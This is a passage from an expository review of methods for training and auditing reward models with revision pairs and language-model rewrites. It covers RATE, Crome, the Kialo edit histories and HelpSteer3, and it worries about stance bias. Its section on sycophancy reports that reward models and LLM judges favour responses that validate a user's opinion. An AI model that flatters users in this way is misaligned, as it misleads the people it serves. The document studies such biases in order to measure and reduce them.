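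Such a count would be less exact than it looks if it relied on the recorded reasons for revisions. Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth found that editors often fix several problems at once, such as a vague phrase and a spelling mistake, while the record lists only one.

### Edited responses from language models

Kialo claims are usually a sentence or two, much shorter than most chatbot responses. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) applied the same idea to 1,282 passages of fiction and literary non-fiction, each 150 to 400 words long, that language models had written and expert writers had then edited. The passages received about eight edits each on average. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of them, presenting each pair in both orders with the edited version labeled as better. They also trained the models on separate quality scores from 1 to 10 for the original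 and the revision.

They tested the models on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, and the best reached an overall accuracy of 74.3%. This is the plain average of its results on the five datasets, which vary a great deal:

| Test dataset | Comparisons | What it compares | Best reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | A published author and an AI imitation | 99.8% | 100.0% |
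| Art or Artifice | 144 | Stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | 1,206 | AI passages and edited versions of them | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | A published author and a student's imitation | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI responses, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

Weighting each dataset by its size lowers the average to 70.0%. The comparison includes the detector, a commercial tool that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, because of a confound in the training data. In every training pair, the worse text is unedited machine prose and the better one contains human edits, so a reward model could do well by recognizing machine prose. The detector shows that this would be enough for a nearly perfect score on Synthetic Mirror. But it can't explain the reward model's result on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, so the model seems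 to have learned something about writing as well.

Two further tests support this. The researchers applied the experts' edits to the test passages one at a time, and the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the reward model had trained only on passages with all of their edits or none. They also had nine professional writers rank three versions of 100 responses: a first draft by a language model, a random automatic edit, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of 20. The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers preferred the higher-scoring version in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point.

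The result on LM Arena is close to chance, and no model in the study did much better, possibly because the public's choices are noisy. But the two responses in each LM Arena pair also differ in content, whereas revision pairs keep the content nearly constant. A model can therefore learn which version of a story is better written without learning which of two stories people would rather read.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in score, so if a reward model trains only on revision pairs, adding a constant to its scores for one text and all of that text's revisions does not change the training loss. The constant can differ for each original text. It could be +1 for every response in favour of rent control and −1 for every response against it, and the labels would not correct this. Revision pairs avoid teaching a reward model to favour a stance, but they don't remove a preference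 for one stance that the model acquired elsewhere, for example in pretraining. They are best suited to training a model to choose among versions of one response.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected edits of ordinary chatbot responses, including code and answers to technical questions. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each response. A separate group of editors then revised the response to follow the three pieces of feedback whose overall verdicts agreed most, and summarized their changes. The dataset has 14,461 responses with human edits.

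In the early rounds, many editors disagreed with the feedback and instead changed what they thought needed changing. In a sample the researchers inspected, the feedback writers were right more often than the editors. The researchers attribute this to editors' incentive to save time by overlooking problems that require a lot of rewriting. Later edits of the same responses did follow the feedback. The researchers used 3,274 of these cases to train a Bradley-Terry reward model to prefer the edit that followed the feedback over both the edit that did not and the unchanged original.

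Comparing two edits avoids the confound in the creative-writing data, because people edited both versions. However, the good edits were longer on average (1,749 characters, versus 1,595 for the bad ones), so a model could still do better than chance by choosing the longer text.

Wang and colleagues then used this reward model to train a language model that edits responses. The editing model had returned about 30% of responses unchanged before this training, and it stopped doing so afterwards. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error, and its score on the easier AlpacaEval fell from 64.4 to 62.8. The reward model clearly discouraged leaving responses unchanged, but it is less certain that it distinguishes good edits from merely different ones.

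The three projects also use different definitions of a better version. On Kialo it is the version moderators accepted, in the creative-writing data the version an expert polished, and for Wang and colleagues the version that followed the feedback. In the last case, annotators who dislike a response's stance can present their objection as feedback, and a conscientious editor will then incorporate it into the preferred version. Using only the feedback with the most agreement among annotators would filter out one annotator's eccentric opinion but not an opinion most of them share.

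### Building a set of revision pairs

A developer who wants revision pairs on disputed questions could proceed as follows:

1. Collect equal numbers of responses on each side of every question, and choose ones that are neither excellent nor hopeless. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, which nobody could improve much, and those rated not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite.
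2. Choose editors who write well and survey their opinions some time before the work begins. Assign responses to them at random, so that supporters and opponents of a position both edit texts on each side.
3. Give the editors a short list of permitted changes, such as correcting grammar, cutting repetition, reordering sentences and replacing vague words. Tell them not to add claims or evidence, or to make the text more or less certain.
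4. Ask for one kind of change at a time, and save every version with a note of what changed. This produces a revision chain with more precise labels than Kialo's.
5. Include some edits that should not win, such as rewordings that are no better than the original and edits that make it slightly worse. Otherwise a reward model can learn to prefer any text that shows signs of editing.
6. Show a random sample of the pairs to new annotators who took no part in the editing. Remove all marks of revision, randomize which version appears first, and allow ties.
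7. Before training, check how well length alone and a single version alone predict the label. Keep all versions of a text on the same side of the split between training and test data.

The sixth step repeats the check of the 315 Kialo revisions without telling the annotators which version came later, and it should include annotators from both sides of each question. If 400 supporters and 400 opponents of a text's stance each judge one pair, and both groups prefer the revision about 90% of the time, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about four points. A much larger gap, such as 92% among supporters and 78% among opponents, would mean that the edits changed something besides the wording. Supporters can see a more forceful argument as an improvement, while opponents may prefer the weaker version. The developer should read the pairs on which the two groups disagree and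 remove that kind of edit from the list of permitted changes.

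## Using language models to write the controlled versions

Human editors can polish an argument for rent control, but having them turn thousands of such arguments into equally good arguments against it would be slow and expensive. A language model can attempt both tasks cheaply. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or about a quarter of a cent per review.

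A rewrite is a version of a text produced by a language model told to change one attribute and nothing else. The model nearly always changes something else too, such as correcting typos, making the tone more formal or even altering the claim. Developers use rewrites mainly to measure what a finished reward model responds to and to make new training pairs, and these off-target changes matter in both uses. When measuring, a developer can estimate their effect and subtract it. Training includes no such correction, so the reward model will learn from any off-target change that regularly accompanies the label.

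Work on stance needs two kinds of rewrite:

| Kind of rewrite | Question it answers about a finished reward model | Label it receives in training |
|---|---|---|
| Change the quality, keep the stance | Does a better argument gain as much on each side? | The better version wins |
| Change the stance, keep the quality | Does one side score higher? | Tie |

A reward model trained only on revision pairs can keep a preference for one side. Stance swaps can reveal that preference or help remove it because, unlike revision pairs, they compare the two sides directly.

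### How RATE estimates an effect

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) measures how much one yes-or-no attribute changes a reward model's scores. For stance, the attribute W could be 1 for a pro response and 0 for a con response. The naive estimate is the average score of the pro responses minus the average score of the con responses. If the con responses contain more typos, this estimate includes the penalty for typos in the effect of stance.

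The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of a response that differ only in the attribute. A dataset contains just one of them, so a language model has to write the other. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. Leaving out the prompt, the single-rewrite estimate for each response is

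- R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) if it does not

Only one text in each comparison has been through the rewriter, so anything the rewriter habitually does counts towards the estimate. RATE rewrites the text a second time, back to its starting value, and compares the two rewrites:

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

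Neither expression includes the original response's score. Averaging the first expression over the responses that have the attribute gives the effect for those responses, and averaging the second over the remaining responses gives the effect for them. The overall estimate weights these two averages by the number of responses in each group. The averages are worth reporting separately because a reward model may penalize losing an attribute more than it rewards gaining it.

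Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two main assumptions. They divide the features of a response into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never alters (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may alter (such as grammar). The direction assumption is that, after a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changed W. The additivity assumption is that the score splits into two parts:

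R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

Under these assumptions, R₂ has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels and leaves the effect of the attribute, R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z).

The proof also assumes that the second rewrite's off-target changes are a fresh draw from the same distribution as the first's. This holds for typo correction, because a corrected word needs no further correction, but not for changes that accumulate. If each rewrite makes the text more formal and so adds d to its score, RATE overestimates the effect by d for responses that start with the attribute and underestimates it by d for those that start without it. These errors cancel in the overall estimate only if the two groups are the same size.

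### Tests where the answer is known

To compare the three estimates on an attribute with a known effect, Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate is −2.0 and the RATE estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero with more typos, while RATE stayed close to it.

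For their next test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that only labels text as positive or negative, so length should have little effect on its output. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. As this share rose, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became steadily more negative, and RATE's estimate did not drift. In a third test, on 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness stayed nearly constant as helpful responses became more likely to be complex. Nobody knows the true effect there, so this test can't show whether the estimate is accurate.

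For reward models in actual use, the naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for sentiment. One of these models was built to correct several biases of an earlier one, including a bias towards length. By RATE's estimate, it improved on length less than the naive comparison suggests.

### Changes that persist and changes that reverse

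In one of the published sample rewrites, the original response asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. Told to make the response more positive, GPT-4o explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding help with tasks, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite restored the negative tone but kept the explanation, and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the effect of sentiment at 0.031. RATE compares the two rewrites, which both contain the explanation, and gives 0.014.

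In another sample, the first rewrite turned a list of what a criminal-justice degree can do into a list of what it can't do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the list positive again. RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment. But the negative version may also be false, and the reward model may have penalized the falsehood. RATE can't separate these explanations, because the claim changed back along with the sentiment.

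This problem is much harder to avoid when the model has to swap the stance of an argument. GPT-4o could reverse the verdict of one film review by changing "worst" to "best". But if it only changes "reject" to "adopt" in "Rent control reduces the supply of homes, so cities should reject it", the reason no longer supports the conclusion. To argue sensibly for the other side, it has to find a new reason, perhaps that rent control protects tenants from sudden rent increases. The reasons then change along with the stance, so any difference in their quality becomes part of the estimated effect of stance.

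Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction given to the rewriter partly defines the attribute. "Argue the opposite" and "argue the opposite with evidence of equal strength" may therefore produce different estimates of a stance effect, so a developer should publish the instruction with the result.

### An illustration with a stance swap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward model scores pro texts 0.5 higher than con texts of the same quality. A con original scores 0 and a pro original scores 0.5. All the originals contain typos, and every rewrite corrects them, which adds 0.3 to the score. In the last two rows, the rewriter also argues the pro side better than the con side, a difference worth 0.2.

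| Rewriter | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good on both sides | Con: 0 | Pro: 0.8 | Con: 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Equally good on both sides | Pro: 0.5 | Con: 0.3 | Pro: 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Better at pro by 0.2 | Con: 0 | Pro: 1.0 | Con: 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Better at pro by 0.2 | Pro: 0.5 | Con: 0.3 | Pro: 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

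With an even-handed rewriter, the single-rewrite estimate is wrong in each direction but averages 0.5 if half the originals are pro. If 80% are con, it averages 0.68. RATE gives 0.5 for any mix.

With the flawed rewriter, RATE gives 0.7 in both directions, so agreement between the directions does not show that the estimate is correct. Varying the number of typos in the originals, as in the tests above, would not reveal the error either, because the estimate would remain 0.7. If the reward model had no stance preference, RATE would still give an estimate of 0.2.

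For stance, the direction assumption is therefore the one to check. A developer could have annotators from both camps select pairs of equally good original texts, one from each side, from a collection like that of Gretz and colleagues, where the same people wrote for both sides. On those pairs, the naive estimate would be the correct 0.5, and RATE's 0.7 would show that the error comes from the rewriter. The developer could also have annotators from both camps rate the rewrites without telling them which texts a model wrote.

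Additivity can also fail. If correcting typos adds 0.3 to a pro text but only 0.1 to a con text, RATE gives 0.7 even when the rewriter treats both stances the same way. That is the correct stance effect for polished texts, but not for the originals.

### Evidence that rewriters change more than they should

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, provide indirect evidence that the direction of a rewrite matters. They trained language models to name behaviours that a reward model seems to favour, and tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Across three explaining models and three reward models, additions raised the score more often than removals lowered it in eight of the nine combinations. In one of these, 65% of additions raised the score and 59% of removals lowered it. Each response was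 rewritten only once, so a rewriter that improves every text would produce this gap, because the improvement would raise scores after additions and offset the drop after removals. Some behaviours may also be easier to add than to remove.

Rewrites that are supposed to keep the stance can also change the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that language models given human essays from 2021 with expert feedback significantly changed the essays' meaning, even when told to make only grammar edits. In a separate study of how people write with these tools, extensive use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Those people were composing essays, so the study doesn't show that a rewriter would make a finished argument more neutral, but it's a good reason to check.

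If a rewrite drifts towards neutrality, the two texts in a pair will differ in stance when they were meant to match. Suppose a rewrite of a pro text improves its quality by 0.5 but weakens its stance from 1 to 0.6. In the 80/20 pool used earlier, pro annotators would choose the rewrite 52% of the time and con annotators 71%. The pooled win rate would be 56%, giving an estimated quality gap of 0.25, half the true value.

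### Controlled pairs for sycophancy and four other features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewrites of rewrites to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They collected 100 questions for each feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, as in "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair.

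The researchers scored these pairs with four reward models and asked three people to judge each one. They report that the reward models favoured the version with the stronger feature in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%, but the one with more jargon only 47.5%. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models chose it less often, while three language models used as judges favoured it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases.

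For sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. This is weak evidence of a fault in the models, because the human judgments were themselves close to random. The published agreement rate implies that all three annotators made the same choice on only about 22% of the pairs with a clear majority, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Perhaps the annotators disagreed about modern art, and those who shared the user's opinion liked responses that endorsed it, but the researchers do not report the annotators' own opinions.

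GPT-4o wrote the sycophantic version under an instruction to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language. The instruction did not require it to take the opposite position on the question. The results therefore concern how a response treats the user and do not show whether a reward model favours one side of a dispute when the user has expressed no view.

### Retraining on the altered versions

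Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce these preferences. They took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither response showed a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. The chosen response remained the winner. Retraining on the new pairs reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied by feature, as these changes in percentage points and their 95% intervals show:

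| Feature | Change in how often the models favoured the stronger feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

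Only the reductions in disagreement for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the models already favoured sycophantic responses less than people did before retraining. Developers should therefore measure the direction of a bias before training against it, especially for stance, where penalising the wrong side would enlarge the bias.

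Another weakness of the new pairs is that GPT-4o rewrote every losing response but none of the winning ones, so a reward model could reduce its loss by penalizing any trace of GPT-4o's style. The measurement pairs avoided this problem because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions. The training pairs could avoid it too if GPT-4o also rewrote the winning responses, which would add one rewrite per pair.

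### Crome

Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) starts from the qualities a reward model should respond to, not from a list of biases. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) began with about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash identify five qualities that matter for the answers. For a question about the causes of global warming, these were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini then produced two kinds of quality pair:

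- It improved one quality of a rejected answer, and the improved version beats the original.
- It damaged one quality of a chosen answer, and the original beats the damaged version.

The researchers also made neutral pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labelling them as tied. For example, a reward model that favours bullet points has to learn not to reward them when neither answer addresses the question.

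Training minimizes a loss with one part for the pairs with a winner and one for the ties:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Here Δ is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much ties count. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. The paper's formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term. This is presumably a slip, since the extra sign would reward large differences between tied answers.

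The table gives the accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that creates extra training pairs from answers to other questions. reWordBench tests whether a reward model's choices stay the same after paraphrases, typos and other superficial changes.

| Test | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
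| RewardBench, overall | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Crome gained most on safety and did worse than RRM on difficult chat. Its overall gain was larger in a version that reads both answers together, which reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM. When that version and RRM each chose among 32 responses to a prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and judged the rest tied. The method also worked with a weaker rewriter, the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT, though overall RewardBench accuracy fell to 85.2%.

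Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are imperfect. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that changing one quality leaves superficial features untouched, but they introduced the neutral pairs partly because a clearer answer may also be longer. The filtering step could also add errors, because it keeps generated pairs that a standard reward model ranks with low confidence or contrary to the label. Some of those pairs are useful for training, but in others the "improved" answer may be no better.

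### Using stance swaps as training pairs

None of Crome's benchmarks tests whether a reward model favours one side of a disputed question, and training on its neutral pairs would not necessarily remove such a preference. If arguments for and against rent control are both paired with a question about soup, the reward model learns to score them equally as answers to that question. It could still prefer the argument in favour when the question is about rent control.

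To address stance, a developer would keep the original question, have a language model write the opposing argument, and label the two as tied. Srivastava and colleagues tested a similar variant, in which they rewrote the rejected answer, keeping its superficial features but matching the quality of the chosen one, and labelled the pair as tied. This variant did best on reWordBench, although they found that the rewritten answers did not match the chosen ones perfectly. For stance, the language model would strengthen the weaker side's argument without changing its conclusion.

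None of the studies described here tested either design. Reber and colleagues measured sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, and Bharadwaj and colleagues varied how far a response validated the user in their sycophancy pairs. Their results do not show how large stance effects are in current reward models, whether language models argue both sides of a dispute equally well, or whether tied pairs would make a reward model more even-handed.

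A tie label is correct only if the two arguments are equally good. If the rewriter's pro arguments are better by 0.2, a reward model that learns to score every pair equally has to subtract 0.2 for being pro, so it would score a pro argument below an equally good con argument. Before labelling swapped pairs as ties, the developer should have annotators from both camps compare the quality of a sample and check that each rewrite makes the intended argument.

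## When a revision changes the meaning

Checking that an edited text still makes the same argument matters for human revisions as much as for rewrites. A revision pair isolates quality because the annotator's opinions are supposed to affect both versions equally. In the notation used for same-stance pairs, q is quality, t is stance and s is the annotator's own side, so the difference in utility is

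u(revised) − u(original) = change in q + s · (change in t)

The last term is zero only if the edit leaves the strength of the stance unchanged. The annotator's other beliefs cancel only if the edit also leaves the reasons and premises unchanged. Many ordinary edits change at least one of these.

### Edits that alter a claim

A revision on Kialo changed the claim that dogs can help disabled people "function better" to say "navigate the world better". This probably made the claim clearer, but it also made it narrower. The original covers anything a dog might do, including keeping someone company or warning of a seizure, while the revision mainly suggests that dogs help people get around. An annotator who agreed with the original because she was thinking of companionship may like the revision less, regardless of how well it is written.

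A hedge weakens a text's support for its side. "Rent control may reduce the supply of homes" commits the writer to less than "Rent control reduces the supply of homes". Opponents of rent control may think the hedge concedes too much, while supporters may find the hedged sentence easier to accept.

An edit can also change the evidence for a claim without changing its wording. One Kialo user added a link to an academic article after the claim that Israel has sold US arms to third countries without authorization. A reader who would have dismissed the unsourced accusation now has a source to consider.

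Replacing "African American soldiers" with "Black soldiers" keeps the claim but changes its connotations. Correcting "insure" to "ensure" in "Elections insure the independence of the judiciary" is a cleaner edit, since hardly any annotator's politics would affect which version they prefer.

### How the Kialo researchers handled changes of meaning

Skitalinskaya and colleagues wanted to compare versions of the same claim, so they tried to remove pairs in which the claim had become a different one. They used the software library spaCy to turn each version into a vector, or list of numbers. They then removed pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and lower values mean they diverge. They inspected the data and found that most such pairs came from users reorganizing a debate.

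After this filtering, the corpus still contained 1,178 pairs whose recorded reason was a change of meaning. Their best model picked the later version in 77.7% of all test pairs, but in only 57.3% of the 232 test pairs with this label. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

The researchers give two explanations: the model saw too few examples of this kind, and the task itself is questionable here, because changing a claim's meaning normally creates a new claim rather than a new version of the old one.

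If the second explanation is right and the two texts make different claims, there is little reason to assume that the later one is better, so some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. The researchers' check that 93% of revisions were improvements covered only clarifications, typo corrections and edits to links, so the figure doesn't apply to these pairs. The low accuracy is also roughly what one would hope for from a model that has learned to judge wording, since wording alone can't determine which of two different claims is better.

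The 1,178 pairs make up only 0.6% of consecutive revisions in the corpus, but edits change the content far more often than that. *Claim Optimization in Computational Argumentation* (Skitalinskaya, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022) sorts 600 Kialo revisions into eight types. Of the 200 clarifications, 43 simplified the claim, which can mean removing information, and 23 elaborated on it by adding information. Some revisions belonged to more than one type, so the two together make up between 25% and 33% of clarifications. If the same is true of the 63,729 clarifications in the full corpus, about 16,000 to 21,000 may have added or removed content. Some simplifications only rearrange a sentence, which would lower this estimate, but it also leaves out another 58 clarifications in the sample that made a claim more specific, as the edit about dogs did.

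### How a hedge changes the label

Suppose an edit makes a pro argument clearer but also hedges its claim. The added clarity raises the text's value by 0.3 for every annotator. The hedge lowers it by 0.4 for pro annotators and raises it by 0.4 for con annotators. Pro annotators then prefer the original by 0.1 and choose the edit 47.5% of the time. Con annotators prefer the edit by 0.7 and choose it 66.8% of the time.

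| Share of pro annotators | Edit's win rate | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.53 |
| Any, if the edit had only improved clarity | 57% | 0.30 |

These annotators all value clarity equally, but the estimated benefit of the edit ranges from almost nothing to nearly twice its true value. If more than 87% of the annotators in the pool held the pro stance, the edited version would lose to the original.

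The effect on a reward model depends on which side the text takes, because annotators dislike the hedge in an argument for their own side. With a pool that is 80% pro, the same edit therefore has a gap of 0.53 on a con argument and 0.05 on a pro argument. A language model trained on these scores would gain about ten times as much from clarifying and hedging a con argument as a pro argument. It could learn to write cautiously for the con side and bluntly for the pro side, even though the developer trained the reward model only on revisions of the same text.

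An evenly divided panel recovers almost the correct gap here, but only because con annotators gain as much from the hedge as pro annotators lose, 0.4 in each case. If con annotators gained only 0.1, the even panel would choose the edit 54% of the time and the estimated gap would be 0.15, half the true value.

When the label comes from an edit history, the annotators are the people who proposed and accepted the edit. Nobody surveyed their opinions, so the developer doesn't know which row of the table applies.

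### What readers infer from an edit

Political scientists face a similar problem when they change a detail in an invented story to see how people react. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that a reader who learns one thing usually revises her beliefs about other things too. If a story calls a country a democracy, she may also imagine it as richer or as a U.S. ally. Her answer then reflects all those beliefs, not just the one the researcher meant to change.

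They call the missing condition information equivalence. Let Z be 1 if a reader sees one version and 0 if she sees the other, and let B be her beliefs about everything the researcher did not mean to change. The condition is that

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader

Assigning versions at random makes the two groups of readers alike, on average, before they read anything, but the versions can still give them different ideas.

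To test the condition, the researchers told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. The researchers asked respondents whether they would support an attack. They also asked about ten background features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They chose nearly all of these features because democracies actually differ from other countries on them.

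In the simplest version of the story, the two groups gave significantly different answers about all ten. The differences followed real patterns. For example, people who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a wealthy, mostly Christian country allied with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that readers used the new information much as a rational person would. An annotator comparing two versions of a claim can do the same. She might take the word "may" as a sign that the writer knows of exceptions, or a link as a sign that the writer has studied the subject.

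The experiment also compared three remedies:

- Some participants read that the situation was general and did not concern a specific country in the news. This made no noticeable difference to the imbalance.
- Some read a story that specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength. This reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but rarely eliminated them, and large differences remained on features such as region and religion.
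- Some read that a fragile democracy had survived or fallen depending on whether an assassin's bullet hit the president in the shoulder or the head. Because chance had decided the outcome, it told readers little about the country's past. This reduced the differences most.

The general instruction asked people to think abstractly, not to set aside their opinions, but its failure is still another reason to doubt that telling annotators to judge only the writing will be enough. Specifying details is easier to adapt to preference data. If both versions of a claim about rent control include "in large cities", annotators can't infer a difference in scope from other changes in wording. But this prevents only the inferences the developer thought of.

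A replication of an earlier welfare study shows how hard it is to anticipate everything readers will infer from a changed detail. The researchers varied an applicant's name, such as Emily or Latoya, to signal race. Adding a rating of the applicant as a worker made readers' guesses about her work experience and criminal convictions more similar across names. Their guesses about whether she grew up poor and whether she would have another child still differed. Changing the name used for a group, as in the edit about Black soldiers, might likewise lead readers to guess at the writer's age or politics.

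### What else changes in the text

Texts can cause the same trouble even if readers infer nothing beyond the words. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, study features that a researcher can change only by changing the text, such as its tone or topic. They call such a feature a latent treatment. A revision alters the one the researcher wants to study, Z, and may also alter others that nobody has measured, B. The reader's response depends on both:

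Y = Y(Z, B)

Comparing average responses to texts with and without Z gives the effect of Z if Z and B are statistically independent across the texts, or if B doesn't affect the response. Randomly assigning texts to readers guarantees neither condition, because it doesn't affect which features occur together in a text.

Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented numbers about campaign ads. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether negative ads reduce turnout but hasn't recorded whether each ad discusses policy.

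| | Turnout without policy content | Turnout with policy content | Share of ads with policy content | Average turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ads | 40% | 50% | 67% | 46.7% |
| Negative ads | 35% | 39% | 25% | 36.0% |

Half of the ads discuss policy. Negativity reduces turnout by 5 points when an ad has no policy content and by 11 when it does, so its average effect is a reduction of 8 points. Comparing average turnout for negative ads and other ads gives a reduction of 10.7 points, because negative ads also contain less policy, which itself raises turnout. Showing the ads to a million randomly chosen people would not correct this error.

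Hedging could confound the effect of clarity in a revision pair, just as policy content can confound the effect of negativity. If editors often hedge a claim when they clarify it, the labels combine the two effects. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many different texts for each treatment, so that other features vary and researchers can measure and adjust for them. Of 29 survey experiments with text that they reviewed, 97% used a single text per condition. A large revision corpus can provide the recommended variety because it contains thousands of clarifications, some with hedges and some without. But if every clarification came with a hedge, no adjustment could separate the two effects.

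They add that these confounders, unlike most in social science, are all in the text, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it. They also warn against adjusting for a feature that is a consequence of the treatment. For example, a negative ad's tone is a consequence of its negativity, so removing the effect of tone would remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. This warning complicates any attempt to separate quality from meaning.

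### Quality is partly meaning

If rent control reduces the supply of homes in some cities and not in others, a hedge makes the original claim more accurate. Accuracy is part of response quality, so subtracting the hedge's effect would also subtract a real improvement. Evidence and relevance raise the same difficulty, because adding a source changes what supports the claim, and making a claim more relevant to the debate changes what it is about.

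If a developer strictly filters out revisions that change the meaning, the remaining edits are mostly to grammar, spelling and word order, so the reward model learns to recognise polished writing. Loosening the filter also keeps edits that improve the evidence or make claims more accurate, but it lets in edits that one side likes more than the other.

In the sample of 600 Kialo revisions, copy editing occurred in all 200 typo and grammar corrections, 52 of the 200 edits to links and 41 of the 200 clarifications. When the three labels are weighted by how common they are in the corpus, copy editing occurs in about 55% of edits with these labels, and more than three-quarters of those are typo and grammar corrections. A filter that allows only copy editing would keep even fewer, because some of these edits also contain another kind of change.

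Ranking candidate revisions by how well they preserve meaning is even less useful, because it favors leaving the text unedited. Skitalinskaya, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth trained BART, an older language model, to improve Kialo claims and had it produce ten candidates for each. When they always picked the candidate most similar to the original claim, 72% of the chosen texts were identical to it.

Choosing candidates mainly for fluency and argument quality avoided this problem but produced more edits that changed the content. This way, BART made a claim more specific 152 times in 600, compared with 59 times for the human editors of the same claims, and elaborated on it 55 times, compared with 23. The researchers judged 60% of its edits better than the original and 16% worse. It sometimes added a conclusion that contradicted the claim. Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes, but a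 developer who replaces human editors with a model should expect a different mix of edits and check it.

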